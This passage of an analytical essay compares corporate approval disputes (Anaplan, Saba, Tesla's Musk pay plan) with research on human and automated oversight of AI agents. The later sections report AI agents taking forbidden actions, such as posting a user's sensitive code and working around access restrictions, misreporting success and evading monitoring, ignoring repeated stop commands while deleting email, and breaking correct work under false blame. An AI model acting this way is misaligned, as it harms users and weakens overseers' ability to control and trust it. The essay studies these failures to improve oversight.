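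According to the shareholder who later sued, Anaplan kept making awards without waiting for consent. The total passed $133 million by 19 May and eventually $157 million. On 23 May the chief executive asked Thoma Bravo to approve $50 million for new recruits. Thoma Bravo objected the same day and then accused Anaplan of breaking the agreement. By 6 June it had negotiated the price down to $63.75 a share, which cost Anaplan's shareholders about $400 million.

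Anaplan's board maintained that the company had kept to the agreement, and the case ended before a trial could settle the point. Cook thought the allegations suggested that the managers either took consent for granted or believed it was easier to ask for forgiveness than permission. If so, their first late request may have encouraged them. But Thoma Bravo was a buyer rather than a colleague, and share prices in Anaplan's industry had fallen since March, so the firm may have been glad of a reason to pay less.

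### When is a vote coerced?

Anaplan's shareholders then had to vote on the lower price, and 98.8% of the votes were in favour. The vote mattered to the managers as well as to Thoma Bravo, because under a 2015 Delaware ruling, *Corwin v. KKR Financial Holdings*, judges won't second-guess a merger once a majority of disinterested shareholders has approved it, unless the company got essentially nothing in return. The rule applies only if the shareholders had the important facts and weren't coerced, and it doesn't cover deals in which a controlling owner has a conflict of interest.

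Delaware judges can find a shareholder vote coerced even if nobody made a threat. They call a vote situationally coerced when the shareholders' present position is so bad that the court can infer little from a yes vote about whether they like the deal. They call it structurally coerced when the vote ties the deal to something else, so that shareholders may be voting because of that other thing.

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Saba Software, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2017) dealt with the first kind. Saba, another software company, had overstated its profits because of a fraud and needed to correct several years of accounts. It repeatedly missed its deadlines, and in 2013 Nasdaq removed its shares from the exchange. The American securities regulator gave Saba until February 2015 to finish. When Saba missed that date too, the regulator cancelled the shares' registration, which made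 them very hard to sell.

Shortly before the cancellation, Saba's board agreed to sell the company to another private equity firm, Vector Capital, for $9 a share, which was below the average trading price over the previous two years. In March 2015 the shareholders could take the $9 or keep shares they could hardly sell. They approved the sale, and one of them sued the directors.

The directors asked the judge to dismiss the case because of the vote. He refused for two reasons. Saba hadn't properly explained why it couldn't finish its accounts or what else it could do if it stayed independent. And on the facts alleged, shareholders might have voted yes only to escape from shares that had become nearly unsaleable under these directors. He ruled only that the vote couldn't end the case before anyone had heard the evidence, not that the directors had done wrong. Weinstein and de Wied (2017),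 in *The Power of Corwin Continues in Saba Software*, knew of no earlier case in which the court had refused to let a vote end a case at this stage, and attributed the result to unusual facts.

Anaplan's shareholders also argued that the vote was coerced, since their own managers had allegedly lost them the $66. Cook rejected the argument because they could have voted no and kept their shares in a working company worth billions of dollars, and there was no sign that the business itself had been damaged. He said the case differed from an earlier one in which investors had been told to choose between a merger and liquidation. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld his decision for the reasons he had given (*In re Anaplan, Inc. Stockholders Litigation*, 2025).

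So even when management created the problem, a deal is coercive only if the alternative is close to intolerable. The judge took a similar approach in *Orman v. Cullman*, a case about the sale of the cigar maker General Cigar. The buyer had insisted on a lock-up, which committed some shareholders to the deal in advance, but the judge found no coercion because the public shareholders could still veto the sale for reasons of their own.

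Cook's ruling makes sense if the question is whether the shareholders wanted $63.75. The new price was 41% above the roughly $45 at which the shares had traded before the deal was announced. If every good offer were coercive because refusing it would be painful, no vote on a takeover would count.

The vote is much less convincing as evidence that the shareholders forgave the managers. A shareholder who was furious about losing $2.25 a share would still have voted yes, because voting no meant losing about $18 more. The shareholders' own lawyer conceded that they hadn't much cared how the price came to be cut, since they couldn't do anything about it. The 98.8% vote is therefore strong evidence of what they thought of the price and almost none of what they thought of the share awards, yet it ended the claim over both. The California rule in the pickle case would have treated the price and the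 awards as separate decisions. The shareholders asked for something similar here, a separate vote on the managers' conduct, but Cook thought *Corwin* had ruled it out.

### Protections that come too late

A controlling owner can put the other shareholders in a worse position than a manager can. Suppose an owner with 60% of a company wants to buy the remaining shares, which are worth £12 each. He and the directors, many of whom he chose, settle on a range of £8 to £9. He offers the usual protections only afterwards, when he agrees to an independent committee to negotiate for the small shareholders and a vote limited to them. The committee may get him up to £9.25 and think it has done well. The small shareholders may approve that price because refusing leaves them in a company run by a disappointed owner.

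When a controlling shareholder buys out the others, Delaware courts normally make him prove that both the price and the process were fair, a standard called entire fairness. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed an exception in *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014). Ronald Perelman's holding company owned 43% of M&F Worldwide and wanted to buy the rest. It announced at the outset that it wouldn't proceed without the approval of both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders. The court held that a controlling shareholder who commits to both conditions from the start, and doesn't interfere with either group, gets the same lenient review as an ordinary buyer. Because he can't force the deal through, the committee can credibly refuse a poor price. He also can't offer a shareholder vote later in place of more money.

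The court then had to decide how early the protections must be in place. In *Flood v. Synutra* (2018), the controlling owner of an infant formula company left them out of his first letter and added them about two weeks later. The majority accepted this because nobody had yet bargained over the price. One judge dissented, preferring a simple rule that the first offer must contain the protections.

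In *Olenik v. Lodzinski* (2019), two energy companies under common control had discussed a merger for months before the protections appeared in a formal offer. They had not agreed on a price, but they had exchanged valuations. The court thought it reasonable to infer that the valuations had already set the range for later bargaining, so the protections had come too late. Earlier figures had the same influence in the water commissioner experiment.

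Delaware's legislature largely abandoned the timing rule in March 2025. Under the amended law, a deal need only include the condition requiring a shareholder vote by the time it goes to the shareholders. A buyout of the small shareholders still needs both the committee's approval and the shareholder vote to qualify for the new protection from lawsuits, but other deals with a controlling owner need only one. The vote must still be informed and uncoerced.

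Companies had reasonably complained that, under *Olenik*, a stray early conversation about price could deprive them of the benefit of an otherwise careful process. But the amendment goes further than it needed to. Lawmakers could have excused casual early talk and still required the protections before serious bargaining. Under the amendment, an owner can settle the price first and add the vote at the end, when small shareholders can only accept or reject the deal. A committee with real power to refuse may still get them a better price, and the law still requires one in buyouts.

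### Musk's pay

In the dispute over Elon Musk's pay at Tesla, the car maker he runs, shareholders voted both before and after he did the work. The Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025) sets out the history. On 21 January 2018 the board approved a plan with twelve parts. Musk would earn each part only if Tesla reached a new level of market value, from $100 billion up to $650 billion, and met a target for revenue or profit. Each part gave him the right to buy another 1% of the company at the January 2018 share price.

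On 21 March 2018, 73% of the votes cast, excluding those of Musk and his brother, were in favour. A shareholder, Richard Tornetta, sued eleven weeks later. The trial didn't take place until November 2022, and by January 2023 Musk had earned all twelve parts.

On 30 January 2024 the Court of Chancery cancelled the whole plan. Musk held only 21.9% of the votes, but the judge, Kathaleen McCormick, found that he had controlled this deal. He had set the pace, and there was no sign that the directors had bargained with him over the award's size. Tesla had also failed to tell shareholders about the directors' ties to him and the flaws in the process, so their approval wasn't properly informed. The directors couldn't show that the plan was fair. The plan had given Musk the right to buy almost 304 million shares at $23.33 each, adjusted for share splits. The shares were worth $191.59 each on the day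 of the ruling, so the order cost him about $51 billion on paper.

Tesla responded by asking shareholders to approve the same plan again. A special committee, which soon had only one member, recommended this after eight weeks of review. Tesla sent shareholders a full copy of the judgment against it and warned that a new pay plan could bring an accounting charge of more than $25 billion. The charge for the old plan had been about $2.3 billion. (Such charges estimate the value of the options and aren't cash.) On 13 June 2024 a majority of the disinterested shares voted for the plan. According to Stites & Harbison's *Second Time's No Charm*, the court later remarked that Musk had in effect declared victory before voting closed.

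The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Tornetta v. Musk* (2024), decided on 2 December, gave the vote no effect. McCormick had four reasons, and thought any one of them sufficient:

- Tesla's directors couldn't overturn a judgment with evidence they had created after the trial.
- They should have raised ratification as a defence much earlier.
- A shareholder vote alone can't ratify a deal in which a controlling owner has a conflict of interest.
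- Tesla's new explanation to shareholders contained important misstatements.

The third is the most relevant to fait accompli pressure. Stites & Harbison explain that the court worried that a controlling owner can retaliate against the company or bypass its board. The directors also said the new committee and vote met the standard in *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide*, but both came six years after the bargain.

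On 19 December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's plan. Its five judges disagreed about whether he and the directors had done wrong, so they decided only whether cancelling the plan was a proper remedy. Cancelling a contract means putting both sides back where they started. McCormick had thought this easy, since Musk hadn't used any of his options and no outsider had an interest in them. The judges replied that nobody could give him back six years of work and it would be unfair to leave him unpaid for it.

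McCormick had also pointed out that Musk had made tens of billions of dollars on the shares he already owned. The Supreme Court held that those gains didn't count, because they weren't what Tesla had promised him for this work. It also held that the directors didn't have to suggest a smaller award that would have been fair, because Tornetta had to prove he was entitled to a remedy. He had dropped his request for anything less than full cancellation, and the court awarded him $1 in damages.

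The decision only partly protects someone who finishes the work under an unfair contract before a court can rule. Tornetta sued when most of the work still lay ahead, but years of litigation made the plan impossible to undo. Even so, the judges said the trial court had wide powers to fashion a smaller remedy, and McCormick herself had said that the board could have paid Musk a healthy amount. Had Tornetta offered evidence of a fair figure, a court might have let Musk keep that much and cancelled the rest. A principal who sues therefore has reason to ask for a partial remedy as well as a complete one.

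### What did the second vote mean?

Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) notes that the Delaware Supreme Court avoided deciding whether the second vote had ratified the plan. The meaning of that vote is still open to argument.

According to the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2025), which had filed a brief on Tesla's side, 72% of disinterested shareholders ratified the plan as best for them and the company. Much supports this reading. Shareholders could read a judge's 200 pages of criticism of the plan. They had also seen the results, as Tesla was worth about $53 billion in March 2017 and had since passed $650 billion. The default was even against Musk, because after the January judgment he would get nothing under the plan unless shareholders acted.

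On the other reading, the 2018 plan was meant to motivate work that Musk had finished by 2024, so the 2024 vote could not serve that purpose. Shareholders could still have had sound reasons to pay him. They might have wanted to keep a promise or to retain him, and two weeks before the January judgment he had said publicly that he would rather build products outside Tesla unless he had about 25% of the votes. The accounting warning also made refusal look expensive. All of these reasons existed only because the plan and the work had come first, or because Musk could harm shareholders if they refused.

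The two votes were almost identical, at 73% and 72%, but they don't show whether the pressure had any effect, because the first group of voters had poor information and the second knew how things had turned out. I think the second vote was a real endorsement of paying Musk but only a weak one of the amount, since Tesla put only the original plan to shareholders. Their choice would have shown much more if Tesla had also offered a plan half the size.

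(Under the 2025 law, someone without a majority generally needs at least a third of the votes to count as a controlling owner, so a chief executive with 21.9% wouldn't. The change didn't apply to Tornetta's case, which was already under way.)

### The case for acting first

Stopping every unapproved purchase also costs companies money. Suppose a machine fails, the factory loses £15,000 each working day until it is replaced, and the board meets in fifteen working days. Waiting for approval would cost the company £225,000. A manager who orders a replacement today may avoid nearly all of that loss, which would save the company money even if he overpaid by £50,000.

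The manager may also know more than the board. He has seen which machines break down and which supplier delivers on time, and much of this is hard to convey in a written proposal. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole argued in 1997 that people who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding good projects. A manager who has to defend every purchase to directors who have never visited the factory may stop suggesting any.

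These are good arguments for giving managers more authority, but they are weaker arguments for letting managers exceed it. The manager should compare acting now with the fastest way of asking, which is seldom the next board meeting. If he could reach the chairman within a day, waiting for an answer would cost £15,000, not £225,000. When Anaplan's managers asked Thoma Bravo to accept the awards to executives, they had an answer within four days, and their next request got one the same day. A software company could probably have waited that long before making most of its awards. The dispute was over about $52 million of awards above the limit, and it cost Anaplan's shareholders $400 million.

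Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, drew a more useful distinction, between decisions that can be undone and those that can't, in his letter to shareholders for 2015. He thought large companies were slow because they used the heavy process suited to irreversible decisions for many reversible ones. On this view, a company should base a manager's spending limit on how much it would lose if it reversed the purchase, not on the price. A £500,000 machine that the seller will take back for £450,000 puts £50,000 at risk, while £120,000 of custom software that nobody else can use puts all of it at risk. A manager with a £100,000 limit could buy the machine without asking, but not the software.

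Letting managers buy returnable machines before getting approval would speed up a lot of harmless decisions, but the company would have to be willing to send a machine back. If its directors tend to keep whatever is already on the factory floor, the option of a refund protects them much less than it seems to. The company could agree on the return date when it grants managers this authority, and have someone other than the manager decide by then whether to keep the machine.

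## How well do people check what AI agents do?

Someone who gives work to an AI agent can check its actions before or after it takes them, as a board can with a manager. But a board might see one unauthorised machine a year, while a programmer who approves every command may make hundreds of decisions a day.

Many of the figures on this come from Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes software by editing files and running commands. It offers the four main arrangements in use in late 2026. A user can have it send a permission prompt before each action, or approve a plan before the work begins. She can let an automated check, a separate AI model, block risky actions while the rest go ahead, and review the finished work herself. Or she can turn the checks off. (Some other systems run an action first and roll it back if it turns out badly.)

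Anthropic has been moving its users away from approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August an automated check would be the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October the company said it would do the same in most of its other apps. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program asks the user again. Many people had already stopped answering prompts before the change, as 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off. At the self-driving company Nuro, AI agents work overnight and engineers review the finished code in the morning.

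### How often AI agents overstep

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI agents do things their users haven't allowed. They collected 44 real cases and built 286 short tasks from them, in settings from travel booking to legal work. For each task, they wrote down what the user had asked for, what would count as finishing, and which actions would go too far. In one task, the user wants to know why some code won't compile and lets the agent consult a forum. In one run, the agent also used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, and then reported the correct fix.

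The test environment didn't block the forbidden actions, because being able to do something isn't the same as having permission, but it always left a permitted way to finish the task. The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and working instructions. The AI agent took at least one forbidden action in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. That rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination of model, effort and harness.

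Even when agents completed the task, they took a forbidden action in 19.1% of runs. More reasoning didn't reduce forbidden actions overall. In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or a tempting item just outside the task, than when an outsider had planted malicious instructions (23.5% versus 17.6%). The typical failure is therefore closer to an agent misjudging his authority, as DeMott describes, than to fraud.

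AI agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. Asking may have helped, but the agents chose when to ask, and those runs may have differed in other ways. The user was also simulated, and was scripted to refuse every forbidden action and to object if one had already happened. A real person might have agreed in advance or not objected afterwards.

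The 19.2% doesn't measure the rate in everyday use. The tasks recreate situations in which AI agents had already gone wrong, which probably pushes the rate up. But the researchers counted only the actions on their lists and set a five-minute deadline for each run, so they would have missed other oversteps and any that emerge over hours or days.

Evidence from ordinary work suggests that serious misconduct is much rarer. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) of the research organisation Transluce studied 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2% involved severe misreporting of success, and about another 2% involved severe evasion of monitoring. Some of the AI agents had merged code into a project's main version without permission. These faults are narrower and more serious than overstepping, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

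Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes its Claude models submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around access restrictions, in some cases on American government sites and with "minimal real-world impact". Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company then cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

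### An instruction that got lost

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment and safety research for "superintelligence" at Meta (Fortune, 2026), connected an AI agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The same request had been working well on a small test inbox.

Willison (2026) reproduced her posts about what happened next. Her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to condense the conversation to keep working, and the condensed version left out her instruction to wait. OpenClaw began deleting email, and at 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. She told it not to at 6:01 and to stop at 6:02, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". It kept issuing commands to clear out old email. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on.

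Accounts differ on how many emails she lost. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, reports that hundreds were deleted. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* reports only that the software tried to delete them.

Afterwards she asked OpenClaw whether it remembered her instruction. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". But her question had just reminded it, so the reply is poor evidence that the instruction was still in its context when it began deleting. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* adds that it apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again. Unlike a manager, who could lose his job for breaking such a promise, OpenClaw has nothing to lose, and it might drop the promise the next time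 it condenses a long conversation.

Yue didn't approve the deletions beforehand, and she objected while they were happening. Her judgement was fine, but her refusal had no effect because only a sentence in a conversation protected her email. The email account itself had no limit on what the software could delete.

### What people approve

An instruction can get lost more easily than a permission prompt, which makes the program wait for an answer. But Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, though they rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them.

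Most of the commands are probably harmless and right to approve, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The directors in the Israeli minutes opposed management about as rarely. The figure for plans suggests that people read them, though some users may reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently. There are fewer plans than commands, and each plan determines a good deal of work.

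To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

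In this experiment, human approval added almost nothing to the automated check. The testers caught six commands that the check had missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

Human reviewers also got worse over time. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed level. People who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which could explain some of the drop. The drop is also consistent with people no longer reading a message they have approved dozens of times without trouble.

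The artificial setting probably made people look worse at checking than they are. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code of their own to lose, and they may have assumed that nothing in it could do real damage. An engineer looking after her own company's customer records would presumably be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it makes the automated check and was about to make it the default. Still, people would have to do more than six times as well on their own projects to match the check's 89%.

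Very careful people may notice when an agent goes beyond what they wanted. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that its automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which its software had gone beyond what the user wanted. Some of those actions were on the list because an employee had refused them. Anthropic conceded that switching to the check could be a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every prompt, and it still recommends that people personally review important changes to systems their customers rely on.

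Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Another AI model graded the harm in each session and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting records from a working database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

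These percentages describe only flagged sessions, so they are weak evidence of how often such harm happens in general. Users were also not randomly assigned to the two arrangements. People who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The comparison is useful mainly because it involves real projects and its result is in the same direction as the experiment's. It also shows that serious damage can follow a person's approval.

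### Habit is a different problem

The testers who approved a dangerous command weren't under fait accompli pressure. They saw the command before it ran, when nobody had spent money on it and it hadn't changed anything. Refusing took one click, and the command wouldn't run if they did nothing. Like the March board in the machine example, they were deciding in advance.

The testers were still rubber-stamping, but out of habit, which needs a different remedy. A company can fight habit by sending fewer prompts and saving them for actions that matter. That wouldn't help directors who have studied one purchase all afternoon and can't bear to write off the money. A full refund might help those directors, but not a tester who never read the command.

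The comparison between March and June assumes that the principal would have checked the action properly in March, and the results also weaken that assumption. If a person's prior approval stops one dangerous command in seven, replacing it with later approval may remove less protection than it seems to. It would remove a lot where people read what they approve, as they seem to with plans.

### Reviewing finished code

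Under the automated check, people mostly see the work when it is complete. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people review it in *Looks Fine to Me*. Each of 36 participants completed six small programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a defect that automatic tests didn't catch. The researchers told participants that these tests covered only basic functions. Before handing over the code, participants could read it, try their own examples or question the agent.

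Reviewers found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to do so, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent about 11 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 6 on tasks where they missed it. A reviewer's stated confidence would therefore be a poor guide to whether they had caught a defect, and the time they spent might be a better one.

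Participants fixed more hidden defects right after seeing code fail, though the effect may have been brief. When a task with a hidden defect came straight after one whose code had obviously failed, they fixed 12 of 24 defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second sample is very small, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Similarly, one person interviewed beforehand described checking the software's work at first, then leaving it alone once it seemed to be doing well.

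This isn't evidence of fait accompli pressure either. Participants could have changed the code in a few more minutes. Most failures happened because they didn't notice the problem, so reluctance to undo the work can't explain those failures.

### Does overseeing wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that boredom is only part of the problem, because "oversight degrades the overseer". People need attention, judgement and knowledge of the work to supervise an AI agent, and they lose all of these by letting it do the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine can do, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared on the rare occasions when they have to step in.

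They add that current designs make checking harder. A user has to pursue her own task while judging the safety of every step, and the software produces text faster than she can read it. Her approvals may then become training data. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, training can favour whatever a tired person approves quickly, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The software's mistakes would then become harder to spot, even if nobody intended that.

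One objection is that people will learn how far to trust AI agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an AI agent takes actions they are supposed to authorise, and that the software is changing too fast for people to form stable habits. Another objection is that better-aligned agents won't need much watching. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this yet, and that training agents on careless approvals is a poor way to align them.

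Their case is strongest on attention, where Anthropic's fall from 17% to 5% fits it well. The evidence that overseers lose their skills over months or years is thinner. Much of it comes from self-reports or from studies of other uses of AI, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues offers mixed support. Skill clearly mattered, since advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, but people with more experience of using AI agents did no worse than the others. The experiment tested only 36 participants at a single point in time, so it could easily have missed a gradual loss of skill.

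Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies. Software could group related actions into one approval request and leave routine properties to automated checks. Reviewers could record their own view before they see the AI agent's recommendation, so that they can compare the two. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and assign reviews only to people who don't benefit from approval. Most users of Claude Code don't meet that last condition, because they approve commands for a job they want finished.

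An automated check fits the first part of this programme but partly conflicts with the rest. It spares people hundreds of pointless decisions but gives them less practice at making the few that matter. Employers could measure the effect on their own staff with another of the paper's proposals, which is to plant known errors in the AI agent's work from time to time and count how many the reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a manager could end up using the scores to judge employees' performance.

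## Would AI agents that act first turn oversight into rubber-stamping?

People who worry about AI agents that act first are relying on something like this argument:

1. AI agents will often act before anyone has approved what they do.
2. Whoever reviews the result will face the same four pressures as the board with the machine: sunk costs, a new status quo, relationships and the difficulty of unwinding.
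3. The same reviewer would have stopped more bad actions if the AI agent had asked beforehand.

If all three claims are true, replacing prior approval with approval after the fact turns oversight into rubber-stamping. None is obviously false, but each holds only for some actions, and there is little evidence for the claim about asking beforehand.

### Will AI agents act first?

AI agents that act first already turn oversight into rubber-stamping for routine work, and many users prefer it. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) had 12 people try a Microsoft research program that browses the web and runs code for its user. Several wanted to leave it working in the background, and one said that "watching what it's doing the whole time" defeated the purpose. Software practitioners vary more in how they oversee agents, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Some set limits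 in advance, some follow the work as it happens and some review the result, depending on the risk, the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and their available time.

Developers are more cautious about actions with serious consequences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator asks for the user's approval before acting in ways that affect the real world, requires the user to watch while it uses sensitive sites such as email, and declines some tasks altogether. Few AI agents, then, are supposed to make a payment first and ask about it later. Agents sometimes overstep their limits anyway, and a developer who labels an action as routine can be wrong about a particular case, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

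### Do the four pressures apply?

Sunk costs look like the weakest of the four. The manager spent £500,000, whereas a failed attempt by an AI agent may use a few pence of computing. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how AI agents can change course mid-task, treats computing and elapsed time as sunk costs and leaves them out of the decision to roll work back. That is the right rule, but users may not follow it, because finished work is attractive and redoing it means more waiting.

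In the Magentic-UI trial, one participant noticed that the program had found only five of six tuna recipes and thought that was probably good enough. Another saw that it was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway. Five recipes may well be enough, but the second case is more worrying because that participant had noticed a good reason to doubt the answer and could have checked it in a minute. But nobody in the trial judged the same work in advance, so these examples can't show that people accepted it because it was already finished.

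An AI agent that acts first shifts the default just as a human agent does. If it rewrites a report and the user never looks at the new version, that version stays. Software makes the default easier to reverse, though, because a program can save the new version as a proposal and discard it unless the user accepts it. A factory can't easily treat a new machine the same way.

An AI agent has no career to protect and is unlikely to hold a grudge. If anything, it may give in too easily. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 365 tasks in which the AI agent's finished work was correct but someone wrongly blamed it for a later problem. The agent had no way to check the accusation, so it should have left the work alone and asked for evidence. The worst model damaged correct work in 60% of its runs. In one task, an agent removed a website's security certificate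 even though it recognised that this would cut off secure access to the site.

The tasks were designed to elicit this mistake, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. Still, a reviewer who writes "this is wrong, please fix it" may get a second bad action. It would be better for her to specify which earlier version she wants restored.

The social pressure returns when other people are involved. An AI agent may have invited forty guests, accepted a supplier's quote or promised a customer a refund. Refusing then lets down someone who dealt honestly, and the customer won't care that a program made the promise. The reviewer may also hesitate to embarrass the colleague who set up the agent.

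### From a file edit to a leaked secret

The difficulty of undoing an action varies most. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three conditions for undoing an action exactly. The user must have a full record of the earlier state, she must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. An edit to a private file can easily meet all three. Sending a password to a stranger fails the last, even if the message is later deleted.

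Researchers sorted 536 tools that AI agents can use into five classes by how far a user could undo their effects. About 62% of the tools only read information. The researchers classed 115 of the other 203 as irreversible, but these labels are a draft written with help from AI. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of the tools, again with AI help, he agreed with the draft on 75 and moved 67 to a class whose effects are harder to undo, so 115 may be too low. The count also doesn't reflect how often agents use each tool. A coding agent may edit a thousand files for every email it sends.

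Even an easy reversal gets harder once other people build on the change. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file after a colleague had added to it, the original text came back but the colleague's work disappeared. Merging the versions kept her additions when she had changed a different paragraph, but someone had to sort out any overlap by hand. In a database, removing a table that an AI agent had created could also delete a row that someone else had since added, and the database then looked exactly as it had at the start.

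Researchers have given little attention to undoing what AI agents do. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep a lasting memory and found that only 27 offered any form of rollback. Fewer still could reverse something outside the program, such as a payment. Commercial products may do better, but users can't assume that an agent's actions can be undone.

AI agents also present their overseers with many small completed actions, a problem that a board seldom has. Suppose an agent handles 500 small jobs a day and gets ten slightly wrong, and each mistake costs the company £2. Finding and reversing a mistake takes five minutes of an employee's time, worth £3. The employee should therefore leave all the mistakes alone, and over 250 working days the company loses £5,000.

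Asking first wouldn't necessarily help. If the employee spent five seconds on each of the 500 jobs, her time would cost about £25 a day and prevent at most £20 of mistakes. The company would do better to review the jobs in bulk. A single command that reversed all ten mistakes for £5 would be worth using, and correcting the instruction that caused them might prevent similar ones.

### Would asking first have caught more?

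People often approve bad actions in advance, like the testers who let most dangerous commands through. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people did better with everyday tasks. Americans who worked outside the software industry supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked an average of 59.6% of the seven.

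They still allowed about 40%, although some of those approvals may have been sensible. Thirty of the 34 let the AI agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

Another 35 people set rules beforehand for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the AI agent then asked, they still approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far. Overall they blocked about 40% of these actions, a smaller share than the people who had set no rules. Yan added some participants to this group later without assigning them at random, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

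*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) comes closer to comparing oversight at two different times. In the study, 248 people used an AI agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, with varying involvement in planning the work and carrying it out. Taking part helped people repair bad plans and correct mistakes. It didn't help them learn when to trust the result, because a plan could sound plausible and be wrong. On some tasks, people made the plan worse. But both kinds of involvement came before the work was finished.

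No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to judge the same AI action either before or after it ran. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning. The lottery suggested earlier for company purchases would be much easier to run with software, because a computer could carry out half the actions, hold back the rest, and give every reviewer the same description and a working undo button.

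Without that experiment, there are decent arguments on both sides. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) argues for checking first because some errors leave no trace. For example, an AI agent may set out to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file just after someone has added a line above them. It then overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. In Althoubi's tests, a shift of one line silently corrupted 99.1% of files edited this way. Someone reviewing the finished work could easily miss the error, but someone asked beforehand to approve "replace lines 40 to 52" would probably miss it too. Althoubi's remedy is an automatic check rather than human review.

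However, a description of an action may not reveal what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and compiles a program again. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can recreate, but in another it deletes the source code and its whole history, because each project's settings define what "clean" means. A person who reads only the command can't tell which will happen.

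Reviewing an action after it is done gives the reviewer information they may have lacked beforehand, but it may also take away their freedom to refuse. The rubber-stamping argument is right about actions that are easy to judge from a description and hard to undo, such as emailing a contract to the wrong company. It is much weaker for an edit to a file with a saved copy, where reviewing the result is probably the better check, provided somebody does it.

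A reviewer who has been approving requests out of habit may check more carefully if the AI agent acts first, because she then has a result to examine. But if the action is irreversible, she can no longer refuse it.

### Acting first, with an undo button

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case in *GoEx* for letting AI agents act first. They thought people would find it easier to judge what an action had done than to read the code for it. Their program carried out an agent's actions and gave the user two protections.

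One was an undo feature. For files, GoEx used Git, a tool that programmers use to keep earlier versions. For a database, it could either wait for the user's confirmation before making changes permanent, or have a language model write a command to reverse them and test that command on a small mock-up of the database.

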